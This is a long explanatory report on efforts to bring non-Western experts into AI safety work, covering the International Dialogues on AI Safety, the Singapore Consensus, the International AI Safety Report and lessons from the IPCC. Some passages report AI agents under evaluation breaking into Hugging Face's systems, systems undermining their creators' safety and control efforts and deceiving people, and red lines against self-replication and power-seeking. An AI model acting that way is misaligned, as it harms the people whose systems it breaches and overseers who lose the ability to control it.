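# Efforts to bring non-Western experts into AI safety: the International Dialogues, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

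## What are these efforts, and why was AI safety expertise called Western?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities and the International AI Safety Report are three efforts, all begun since 2023, to bring experts from more countries into the discussion of how advanced artificial intelligence might cause harm and how to prevent it. The Dialogues are private meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, who sign a joint statement at the end. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that came out of a conference in Singapore in 2025, with a new edition after a second conference in 2026. The Report is a survey of the evidence on AI risks, written by independent researchers with advice from a panel nominated by some thirty governments. When these efforts began, the best-known researchers on the subject worked mostly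 in the United States and Europe, and governments discussed it mostly in groups of rich countries.

### The terms

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. People disagree over which harms it should cover. Some focus first on what could go wrong as the most capable systems improve. Others start with deployment harm, which comes from how and where people use a system. For example, a hospital might rely on a wrong machine translation, or a welfare office might let software reject a claim with no appeal. This disagreement affects who counts as an expert, since someone can know a great deal about a welfare system and nothing about how to test a language model.

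General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and includes some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. On that definition, the frontier moves as models improve, and a country can use AI heavily without having any company that develops frontier models.

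Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. This is close to the wording in the second full edition of the Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Other groups define it differently, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) shows. The scientists who met for the Dialogues in Shanghai in 2025 added that the systems must pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The European Commission's code of practice does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, required only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

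Writers use "loss of control" in different senses, so a reader has to know which one is meant. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel, judged with colleagues that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their sense. Seven months later the UN panel assessed an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said that three things researchers had long warned about were now present together outside the laboratory: the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, they were able to act on it, and their surroundings let them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

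A model trained in California can be used anywhere with an internet connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives as its reason for international talks that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. This reason is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once a developer releases one, nobody can recall it, and people abroad can remove its safeguards. Sumaya Nur Adan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, gives another example. If one country fails to stop the publication of software that helps to design biological weapons, everyone else is exposed.

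But this reasoning supports two different lists of participants. Preventing a disaster at the frontier requires the countries that build frontier systems, chiefly the United States and China, while nearly every country, including the poorest, must take part if people are to have a say in risks that others impose on them. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, argues for the longer list on both grounds. (The Global South is, loosely, Africa, Latin America and much of Asia; some authors prefer "Global Majority".) She adds that these countries have expertise of their own, for instance from the data-gathering and labelling work that AI companies buy there. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues separately for sending scientists as well as diplomats, because relations between governments are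 strained and talks between scientists can help to "depoliticize" them.

### Where the researchers were

The best counts of AI safety research by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a very large collection of research papers, and it credits a country with an article if at least one author works there. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022. *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023, which makes it the count closest to when the three efforts began. ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024.

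| Share of AI safety articles | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Most-cited articles, with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Most-cited articles, with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

European authors had a hand in 19% of the articles in the first period and 18% in the second.

The top row does not show that American dominance has ended, because ETO's data or method must have changed between editions. The middle column implies about 13,500 American articles (30% of roughly 45,000), but the last column rests on only 11,829. That count should have risen, since the last column replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Growth rates within the newest edition are more reliable. Chinese output grew by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%, which put India fifth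 in the world, just behind Britain. Indian articles average 13 citations, against 48 for American ones, though part of that gap may exist because recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

The top institutions were more heavily American than the authors were. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford led the 2018–2023 count, and the only non-American institution in the top ten was Tsinghua University in Beijing, in fifth place. In the newest edition, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are second and third. No country in Africa or Latin America makes the top ten in any of the newest country tables. China's position looks weaker relative to its total AI research. According to an earlier ETO study reported by Semafor, safety papers made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones.

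These counts have two limitations. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it undercounts China's research by an unknown amount. It also defines safety very broadly, including work on algorithmic fairness, explainable models and gender bias. The counts do not isolate the much smaller community that worries about loss of control, which could well have been more concentrated in a few American and British institutions. Funding is even harder to locate, because ETO counts articles and not grants. One small sign is that the guests at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit included two large American philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Group, but no comparable funder from Asia, Africa or Latin America.

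"Western" was a fair description of most of the AI safety field, but not all of it. China was already the second-largest producer of safety research in 2023, but it lacked a regular place in the meetings where Western researchers and officials discussed the subject.

### The clubs, and Bletchley

Governments were already discussing AI before 2023, but in small groups. Adan names the G7 of large rich democracies, the OECD (an organisation of 38 mostly rich states) and the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members. By her count, the OECD had four members from the Global South (Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica) and the Partnership had five (Mexico, Turkey, Brazil, India and Senegal).

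She fairly presents the case for a small group. A small and similar group agrees faster. Only a few countries host the leading companies, so they can reduce most of the risk alone, at least for now. Rules that start in a club also often spread. The EU's data-protection law shaped practice around the world, and the OECD's minimum tax plan grew to include more than 130 countries. She replies that clubs can also undermine later agreements. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, both projects of major economies, seem to have faltered partly because the countries left out did not trust them. These cases offer some support for her view, but treaties can fail for many reasons, and neither case concerned a technology that so few countries could build.

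The UN's advisory body on AI later measured this exclusion by checking which states had signed up to each of seven prominent international initiatives. According to a presentation published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to all seven. Another 118 countries belong to none, including nine of the top 60 AI nations. The UN described the missing countries as "primarily in the Global South". The count slightly overstates the exclusion because it omits initiatives that a state joined only through the EU or the African Union. The seven initiatives also include the AI principles of the G20, whose members include China, India and Brazil, so the big developing countries were never wholly excluded. Still, UN Geneva (2025) described a General Assembly meeting in September 2025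 as the first time that all 193 member states would have a say in international AI governance.

The British government broke with the habit of keeping such talks within a small club of countries when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It had to defend the choice at home, where Downing Street argued that it was important to invite all the world leaders in AI (Guernsey Press, 2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments as guests, among them Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A list of AI leaders alone would have been shorter, and Downing Street's argument explains China's invitation better than Rwanda's.

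The experts were less geographically diverse than the governments. Of the 46 academic and civil-society bodies on the list, six came from outside Europe and North America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, the National University of Singapore, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Six of the 40 companies and industry bodies also came from outside Europe and North America, five from East Asia and one, Rise Networks, from Nigeria.

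Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration, including China and the United States. Chile signed although it was not on the published list, and New Zealand was on the list but joined only in October 2024. The signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The summit also gave the Report its mandate.

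### The three efforts

The Dialogues began in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names the organisers as FAR.AI (an AI safety research organisation), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Two Western scientists, Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, started the series with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, now separate from FAR.AI, runs it. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings up to the one in London in 2026. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, classes the Dialogues as Track II, the diplomats' term for talks among private experts on matters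 between states.

Singapore's government convened the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight drafted the text, the participants commented, and the organisers revised it over several rounds. It covers only technical research, not policy. The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries.

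The Report has the closest ties to governments. Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, his institute in Montreal. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version, appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, not including the United States, and the same three organisations. The panel gives technical feedback, while the writing team decides what goes in.

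The UN General Assembly established a fourth body, its own scientific panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | First Dialogue, Ditchley Park |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; mandate for the Report |
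| March 2024 | Second Dialogue, Beijing |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; interim version of the Report |
| September 2024 | Third Dialogue, Venice |
| January 2025 | First full edition of the Report |
| February 2025 | Paris summit |
| April–May 2025 | First Singapore meeting; Singapore Consensus published |
| July 2025 | Fourth Dialogue, Shanghai |
| August 2025 | UN resolution establishing the UN scientific panel |
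| February 2026 | Second full edition of the Report; appointment of the UN panel's 40 members |
| May 2026 | Second Singapore meeting |
| By early June 2026 | Fifth Dialogue, London |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report; second edition of the Singapore Consensus |
| September 2026 | UN panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach |

People from more countries clearly take part in international AI safety work than in early 2023, but it is much less clear how much influence they have. A Chinese computer scientist who co-founded the Dialogues and a Kenyan nominee who comments on someone else's draft are both newcomers to the old circle, but their positions have little else in common. For both, the question is whether they gained influence over the group's conclusions or only lent their names to them.

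## What separates real participation from its appearance?

Seeing who influenced a result is much harder than counting the countries on a list of participants. Two works from the 1960s help to distinguish taking part from having influence. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote about what it means to represent somebody, and Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on its housing programmes, wrote about what happens when officials invite the public to take part in their plans. Neither wrote about international panels of scientists. The best-studied of these panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

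### Resembling people and acting for them

Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) defines representing people as making them present again when they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four senses she distinguished. Formal representation concerns how someone came to hold a position and whether constituents can remove them. Symbolic representation depends on whether constituents accept the person as standing for them. Descriptive representation means resembling constituents, which can be in appearance, experiences or interests. Substantive representation means acting on their behalf and in their interest.

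If a hospital appoints three mothers to a committee planning a maternity ward, the patients have descriptive representation because the mothers resemble them. If the mothers say little and a childless accountant persuades the committee to pay for more midwives, the accountant has provided the substantive representation.

Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of a man called Jones, who is bad with numbers. If she did what Jones would do, she would give up on the figures and probably make the wrong decision. So she has to do either what Jones wants or what is best for him, and theorists have long disagreed about which. A scientist whom a government nominates to comment on the Report is in a similar position. She may be an excellent judge of language models and have little idea what people at home want from them.

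One answer favours small groups of able people. Pitkin attributes to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke the view that an interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If that is right, a few able people can work out what is good for a country without resembling or consulting its citizens. Some questions in AI safety do look like this. For example, whether a user can remove a model's safeguards does not depend on the nationality of the person who checks. But the question of which harms to check for first is different, because people in different places face different harms.

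*Political Representation*, an article in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, defines a representative as someone who acts in people's interest and responds to their wishes, and argues that a representative should never be an independent expert. By that definition, the independent researchers who write the Report represent nobody. This seems too strict for a survey of scientific evidence, which readers value partly because its authors take no instructions. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes between punishing representatives who do badly and requiring them to explain what they did and why. The second kind of accountability is a more modest demand. Voters cannot dismiss a scientific author, but the author can still explain how she dealt with a criticism.

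### The ladder

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked its forms by how much power citizens had over the outcome. Her examples came from federal programmes for poor American neighbourhoods, mostly Model Cities.

| Rung | What happens | Her grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on advisory boards to win their support | Non-participation |
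| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the participants and leave the problem alone | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late in the planning | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | People give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will use them | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | People may advise, but officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | The two sides negotiate and share decisions | Citizen power |
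| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |

At a consultation in New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents that attending counted as participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on each part of a proposal the residents had not helped to write. An observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood".

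Residents of Philadelphia did much better. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages and wanted community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, won time to review the application, and handed back a new section on citizen participation, which the city included word for word. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff, and the power to hold back any plan until the two sides had settled their differences. The city council still made the final decision. By Arnstein's count, about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of them residents had forced the city to share power.

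Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and there might be 150 rungs in real life. One of her cases shows that even consultation, a low rung, can correct experts' mistakes. Planners in Denver thought that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions.

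Arnstein's ladder fits a scientific panel imperfectly. She thought residents should have more power over plans for their own streets, but it would be odd to say that a report on evidence improves as its participants' governments gain power over the text. The IPCC has faced this problem.

### The climate panel

The IPCC has 195 member governments, and its unpaid authors review published research. Under its rules (IPCC, 2013), governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and a Bureau of experts elected by the governments chooses from these nominees. The Bureau can also choose people it knows through their publications. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

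Countries differ in how they nominate IPCC authors. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, interviewed authors for Carbon Brief, a climate news site. Adam Standring, a sociologist who studies the panel, told her that some governments simply forward the CVs they receive, while in others "you have to be 'friendly' to the government". One African author never heard back from the national office and got in through an observer organisation. Yamina Saheb, who works in Paris and has French and Algerian citizenship, first applied through France. The French office warned her about the competition, so she applied through Algeria and succeeded. She counts as French in data based on where authors work and as Algerian in data based on citizenship.

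The newest figures come from Tandon (2025), *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, and the panel's own announcement (IPCC, 2025). Published figures disagree because Tandon counts authors by the country of their institution, while the IPCC counts them by citizenship and adds "economies in transition" to developing countries, as an earlier count by Carbon Brief explains.

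| Assessment report | Authors at Global South institutions (Tandon) | Authors from developing countries and economies in transition (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 11% | |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | | 37% |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh, due 2028–29 | 42% | 51% |

A study in the journal *Climate*, cited in PreventionWeb's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, gives lower figures of 31% for the fifth report and 35% for the sixth. All the counts rise, but the increase took more than thirty years and is uneven. Europe has more than 200 authors on the seventh report, South America about 80 and Africa about 70. Tandon's definition of the Global South includes all of Asia except Japan, so an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco counts towards the 42%. Arnstein's warning about blocs applies here because a Saudi oil economist and a scientist from an island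 being submerged by rising seas may want opposite things from a climate report.

Formally, each IPCC working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and each chapter's two lead authors are paired the same way. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes (2025), a political scientist who has studied the panel since 2008, describes its technical support units, small offices that coordinate hundreds of authors and enforce deadlines. The developed-country co-chair's government pays for them, and historically almost all of the staff worked at that co-chair's institution. As a result, she writes, the developed-country co-chairs' "scientific visions, expertise and research networks" dominated the reports. The panel has since made more effort to support the developing-country co-chair.

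Authors told Tandon much the same about meetings. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired a working group for the IPCC's sixth report, said better numbers were different from "actually having agency once you're in the room". In an IPCC survey, only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. The survey is a rough guide at best, since 533 of the 1,520 people contacted replied and 9% of respondents were from Africa.

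Participation also depends on whose research the authors read. IPCC reports assess existing literature, and Hughes found that this literature has little data on some of the most vulnerable regions and treats developing countries' concerns less adequately. Saheb said that authors may in theory cite work in any UN language, but that "in practice, everything is in English". She thought paywalls were the biggest barrier, since richer universities pay for journals that poorer ones cannot afford. Even a balanced team of authors would therefore be working from research that underrepresents poorer countries. AI safety seems to have the same problem, since ETO found that no African or Latin American country is among the ten largest producers of safety research.

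### Six tests

These cases suggest six questions to ask of any body that claims wide participation:

1. Who chose the participants?
2. Who drafted the text?
3. Who could object, and have the objection recorded?
4. Did the content change?
5. Who paid and hosted?
6. Did participants gain something they could use at home?

The six tests measure influence, not accuracy. A small group in California could be right about the dangers of AI and still fail all six. A body could also have members from every country and have no effect. Model Cities residents attended as many as five meetings a week, but most had little say in the plans.

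Organisers who choose the participants themselves can leave out people likely to disagree with them. Arnstein described officials who put a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people on a board, where the majority could easily outvote them. Government nomination prevents organisers from doing this, but a ministry may nominate only loyal experts, and an organiser who chooses by published work might assemble a more independent group. The IPCC combines the two methods, which is better than using either alone because a scientist whose government ignores her can still be chosen by another route. The UN scientific panel used a different method, in which the General Assembly appointed the members.

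Whoever writes the first draft decides what the text is about, and everyone else reacts to it. This is why the Philadelphia residents wrote their own section. But drafting takes a lot of unpaid time. Roberts saw authors with the fewest resources drop out during the long sixth assessment, so an offer to share the writing may favour people whose universities give them time for it. A large team can also write a worse document than a small one. A small drafting team that seriously revises its text after criticism could give newcomers more influence than a large team in which they each write a paragraph.

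**Objection**

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and by consensus. If they cannot agree, the rules provide for explaining the differing views and, "upon request", recording them. Lead authors must also set out competing views that have significant scientific support. The panel publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders can check how the authors responded to a criticism.

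But a right to object can also be used to obstruct. Governments have used line-by-line approval to reword and remove passages. In 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates appeared to be slowing down a session while in contact with an American industry group. Written comments with published replies offer much of the benefit without giving anyone a veto. They still depend on people speaking up, and 32% of respondents to the IPCC's survey named a lack of confidence to challenge others as a barrier, so a lack of objections might not mean that everyone agreed.

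One sign of real participation is that newcomers change the content of the document. This comes closest to what Pitkin meant by substantive representation, and Denver is the model case. Such influence is hard to measure, because the text may stay the same if the newcomers already agreed with it, or change because the science advanced. Findings about what a system can do should not vary with the authors' nationality, so influence is more likely to show in the choice of risks, the examples and the order of priorities. Earlier drafts help a great deal, if the organisers publish them.

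The support units show that funding can shape a report without anyone giving an order. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents had their own budget and could hire planners who answered to them. Still, the money will usually come from a rich government or foundation. The IPCC's trust fund pays for delegates and experts from poorer countries to travel, and refusing such money on principle would mostly keep those people at home. A single funder proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to look harder at the drafting and the objections.

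Participants can benefit even if they don't change the text. Hughes reports that reviewing drafts builds competence inside governments. In the IPCC's survey, 93% of respondents said they had learned something and 81% said their international reputation had grown. Career gains for individuals are not the same as gains for their country, though. Roberts also said that employers in her field often see the work as a distraction. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian scientist who joked that climate change was his hobby, worked on three assessments without Brazilian funding.

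Training may also be what people get instead of influence. In *Global Climate Excellence*, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste welcomes 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition to the seventh assessment, where they will support the chapter teams, mainly with technical and coordination work. This might prepare them to lead chapters next time, or it might supply the chapters with cheap labour. We can find out by seeing how many of them are lead authors in the eighth assessment.

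## What did the International Dialogues on AI Safety agree on, and who took part?

The scientists in the Dialogues have signed five joint statements on what governments and AI companies should do. Comparing the statements shows which demands the scientists added, repeated and dropped.

### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park. The organisers' press release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), confirms this and includes the full statement with its 19 signatories. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* instead places the meeting at Bletchley Park, the site of the governments' summit.

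The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the shorter term, they worried about people bypassing models' safety filters, and they thought frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They asked governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, so that officials would know which models exist. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and have independent auditors check the security and safety of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave, because a wrong prediction would be a warning that a developer did not understand its own system.

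The group also wanted red lines, meaning limits that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy of it immediately. This is practical for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres but far harder for an open-weight model, and the signatories did not explain how a government could reach copies on private computers.

The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Only a small fraction of AI papers in the United States or China concerned safety, so if spending followed a similar pattern, a third would have been a very large increase. But the signatories did not define safety research. A company that used a definition as broad as ETO's could reach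 a third much more easily than one that counted only work on loss of control.

The group met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who shared a Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with Bengio, signed for the first time. At Ditchley Park the group had asked for red lines without saying where they should run. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) (IDAIS is short for the International Dialogues on AI Safety), the signatories named five and added that the list was not exhaustive:

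1. Replication and improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. Power-seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
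5. Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

A system crosses the line on cyberattacks if it can carry out a damaging attack, even if it never does, and regulators could in principle test for that before release. The line on power-seeking depends on what a system does, which may become clear only when people are using it. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are also open to interpretation. The signatories seem to have known this, because they asked for methods of testing each line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it. Developers would bear the burden of proof, and could meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

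For enforcement, the signatories extended registration to training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above a threshold of computing power or capability. They also proposed that international auditors check whether each country's rules met a global standard, and that access to global markets depend on the result. This went well beyond the group's requests at Ditchley Park. Governments would have to give the auditors a great deal of power, and the signatories did not specify which markets they meant. They kept the demand for a third of AI research budgets.

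### Venice and Shanghai

In September 2024 the group met in Venice and produced its most detailed plan for new institutions, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In economics, a public good is something that people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others, such as street lighting. Markets tend to supply too little of it. A method for stopping models from deceiving their makers would be a public good if its inventors published it. The English statement from Ditchley Park had already described AI safety as a global public good, but its Chinese version used the vaguer phrase "common interest of the whole world". The Chinese version from Venice uses the economists' term.

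The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from the competition over AI capabilities. Safety and capabilities are hard to separate in practice, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a company. The statement also contained three proposals.

To prepare for emergencies, each state would set up a domestic authority able to detect and respond to serious AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on minimum measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, setting tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and planning for a severe incident.

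Under the safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds, capability levels suggesting that a model may be close to one of the Beijing red lines. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Before deploying a model above them, its developer would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training. Developers would have to keep monitoring the system after release.

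Engineers in other dangerous industries routinely make safety cases. But the signatories also wrote that nobody had yet developed the science to control AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. If they are right, no developer could make a high-confidence case for such a system today, and the framework would amount to a temporary ban. Some signatories may have wanted that, but they did not say so.

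Verification matters most for relations between the United States and China, because neither government is likely to restrain its own developers on the other's word. The signatories therefore asked for research into how to check the claims that developers, and eventually states, make about their systems. They suggested independent audits, software that keeps a record for auditors, and mechanisms built into AI chips. To pay for this, they proposed new funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, but they did not repeat the earlier figure of one third.

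The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and especially about systems that deceive people. At Ditchley Park the signatories had described loss of control as a danger from future systems, but in Shanghai, according to IDAIS, they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

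"Propensity" is the bolder half of that claim, because it is harder to show that a model tends to mislead people in ordinary use than that it can do so in a test that rewards deception. The signatories backed the claim with several examples and case studies. A system crosses the Beijing line on deception only if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators, so undermining a safety measure does not necessarily cross it.

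The Shanghai group asked developers to evaluate their systems rigorously before and after release, and to have people deliberately attack them to find faults. It also called for red lines that states could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Finally, it asked researchers to design systems that are safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. Only this last request added much to what the group had asked for in Venice.

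In September 2025 a larger group of more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They did not say what the lines should be. Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed both this call and the Beijing statement. Transformer doubted that the call would change policy, mainly because the American government was opposed.

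### London

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the full statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement addresses attacks by people who use AI, above all terrorists, criminals and lone individuals without government backing.

The signatories predicted that within a year such people, even with minimal capacity, would gain access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Unlike most claims in the statements, this one can be checked by April 2027, though "some" leaves room for dispute. The signatories asked governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to develop their own capacity to test what frontier models can do in an attack. They also wanted governments and developers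 to agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A delay gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses that a model can find, and it matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The signatories wanted a legal compact to set the thresholds, not voluntary promises alone.

The signatories thought biological misuse was developing more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols and finding out why an experiment had failed. By mid-2025 they could help non-experts with some steps of practical laboratory work. The signatories wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen every order for dangerous sequences. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biology from the training data, because it is harder for a user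 to add knowledge a model never had than to strip out its refusals. They acknowledged that filtering would only slow the spread of these capabilities.

The London statement is about three times as long as the one from Ditchley Park and much more practical, but the signatories proposed weaker institutions. They dropped the phrase "red lines" and did not specify what share of research spending should go to safety. Instead of the international body they had wanted in Venice and Shanghai, they asked for national testing and for countries to share information about threats. Their choice of subject may have made agreement easier, since Chinese and American experts can both condemn terrorists without criticising their own governments or companies.

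The signatories mentioned loss of control mainly as a later risk, but the Hugging Face breach came only three months after the meeting. They were right to expect cyberattacks, but no terrorist was involved in the breach. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 researchers in asking for an international body to oversee containment standards, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The idea of such a body had returned within six months, with the laboratories themselves as the main concern.

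### How the group writes a statement

The organisers publish the final texts but only outline how the group writes them. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists in Venice spent the first half of the event developing the statement, then presented it to policy experts who joined for the second half. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) adds that the text came out of sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance.

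The other meetings followed much the same pattern. In Beijing, the scientists spent a day on discussion and the statement. The next day they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Shanghai, they presented their statement to officials and executives after the technical discussions. In London, the participants drafted and signed their statement over three days, according to Tsinghua University.

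In these accounts, officials hear the result but do not negotiate the wording, whereas governments have far more control over the IPCC's summaries. The officials' limited role leaves the scientists free to propose things that governments dislike, such as the market penalty in the Beijing statement, but it also means that no government has committed itself to anything.

Not everyone who signed a statement helped draft it. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement, but she arrived on the second day with the policymakers to whom the scientists presented it. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of its hosts, but he is not listed as a signatory, and the organisers do not explain why. Their accounts also do not identify the drafters, include earlier versions or record any dissent, so outsiders cannot tell which side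 proposed a passage or what anybody gave up to reach agreement. Staff or participants probably prepared some of the London statement beforehand, since such a detailed text would be hard to write from scratch in three days.

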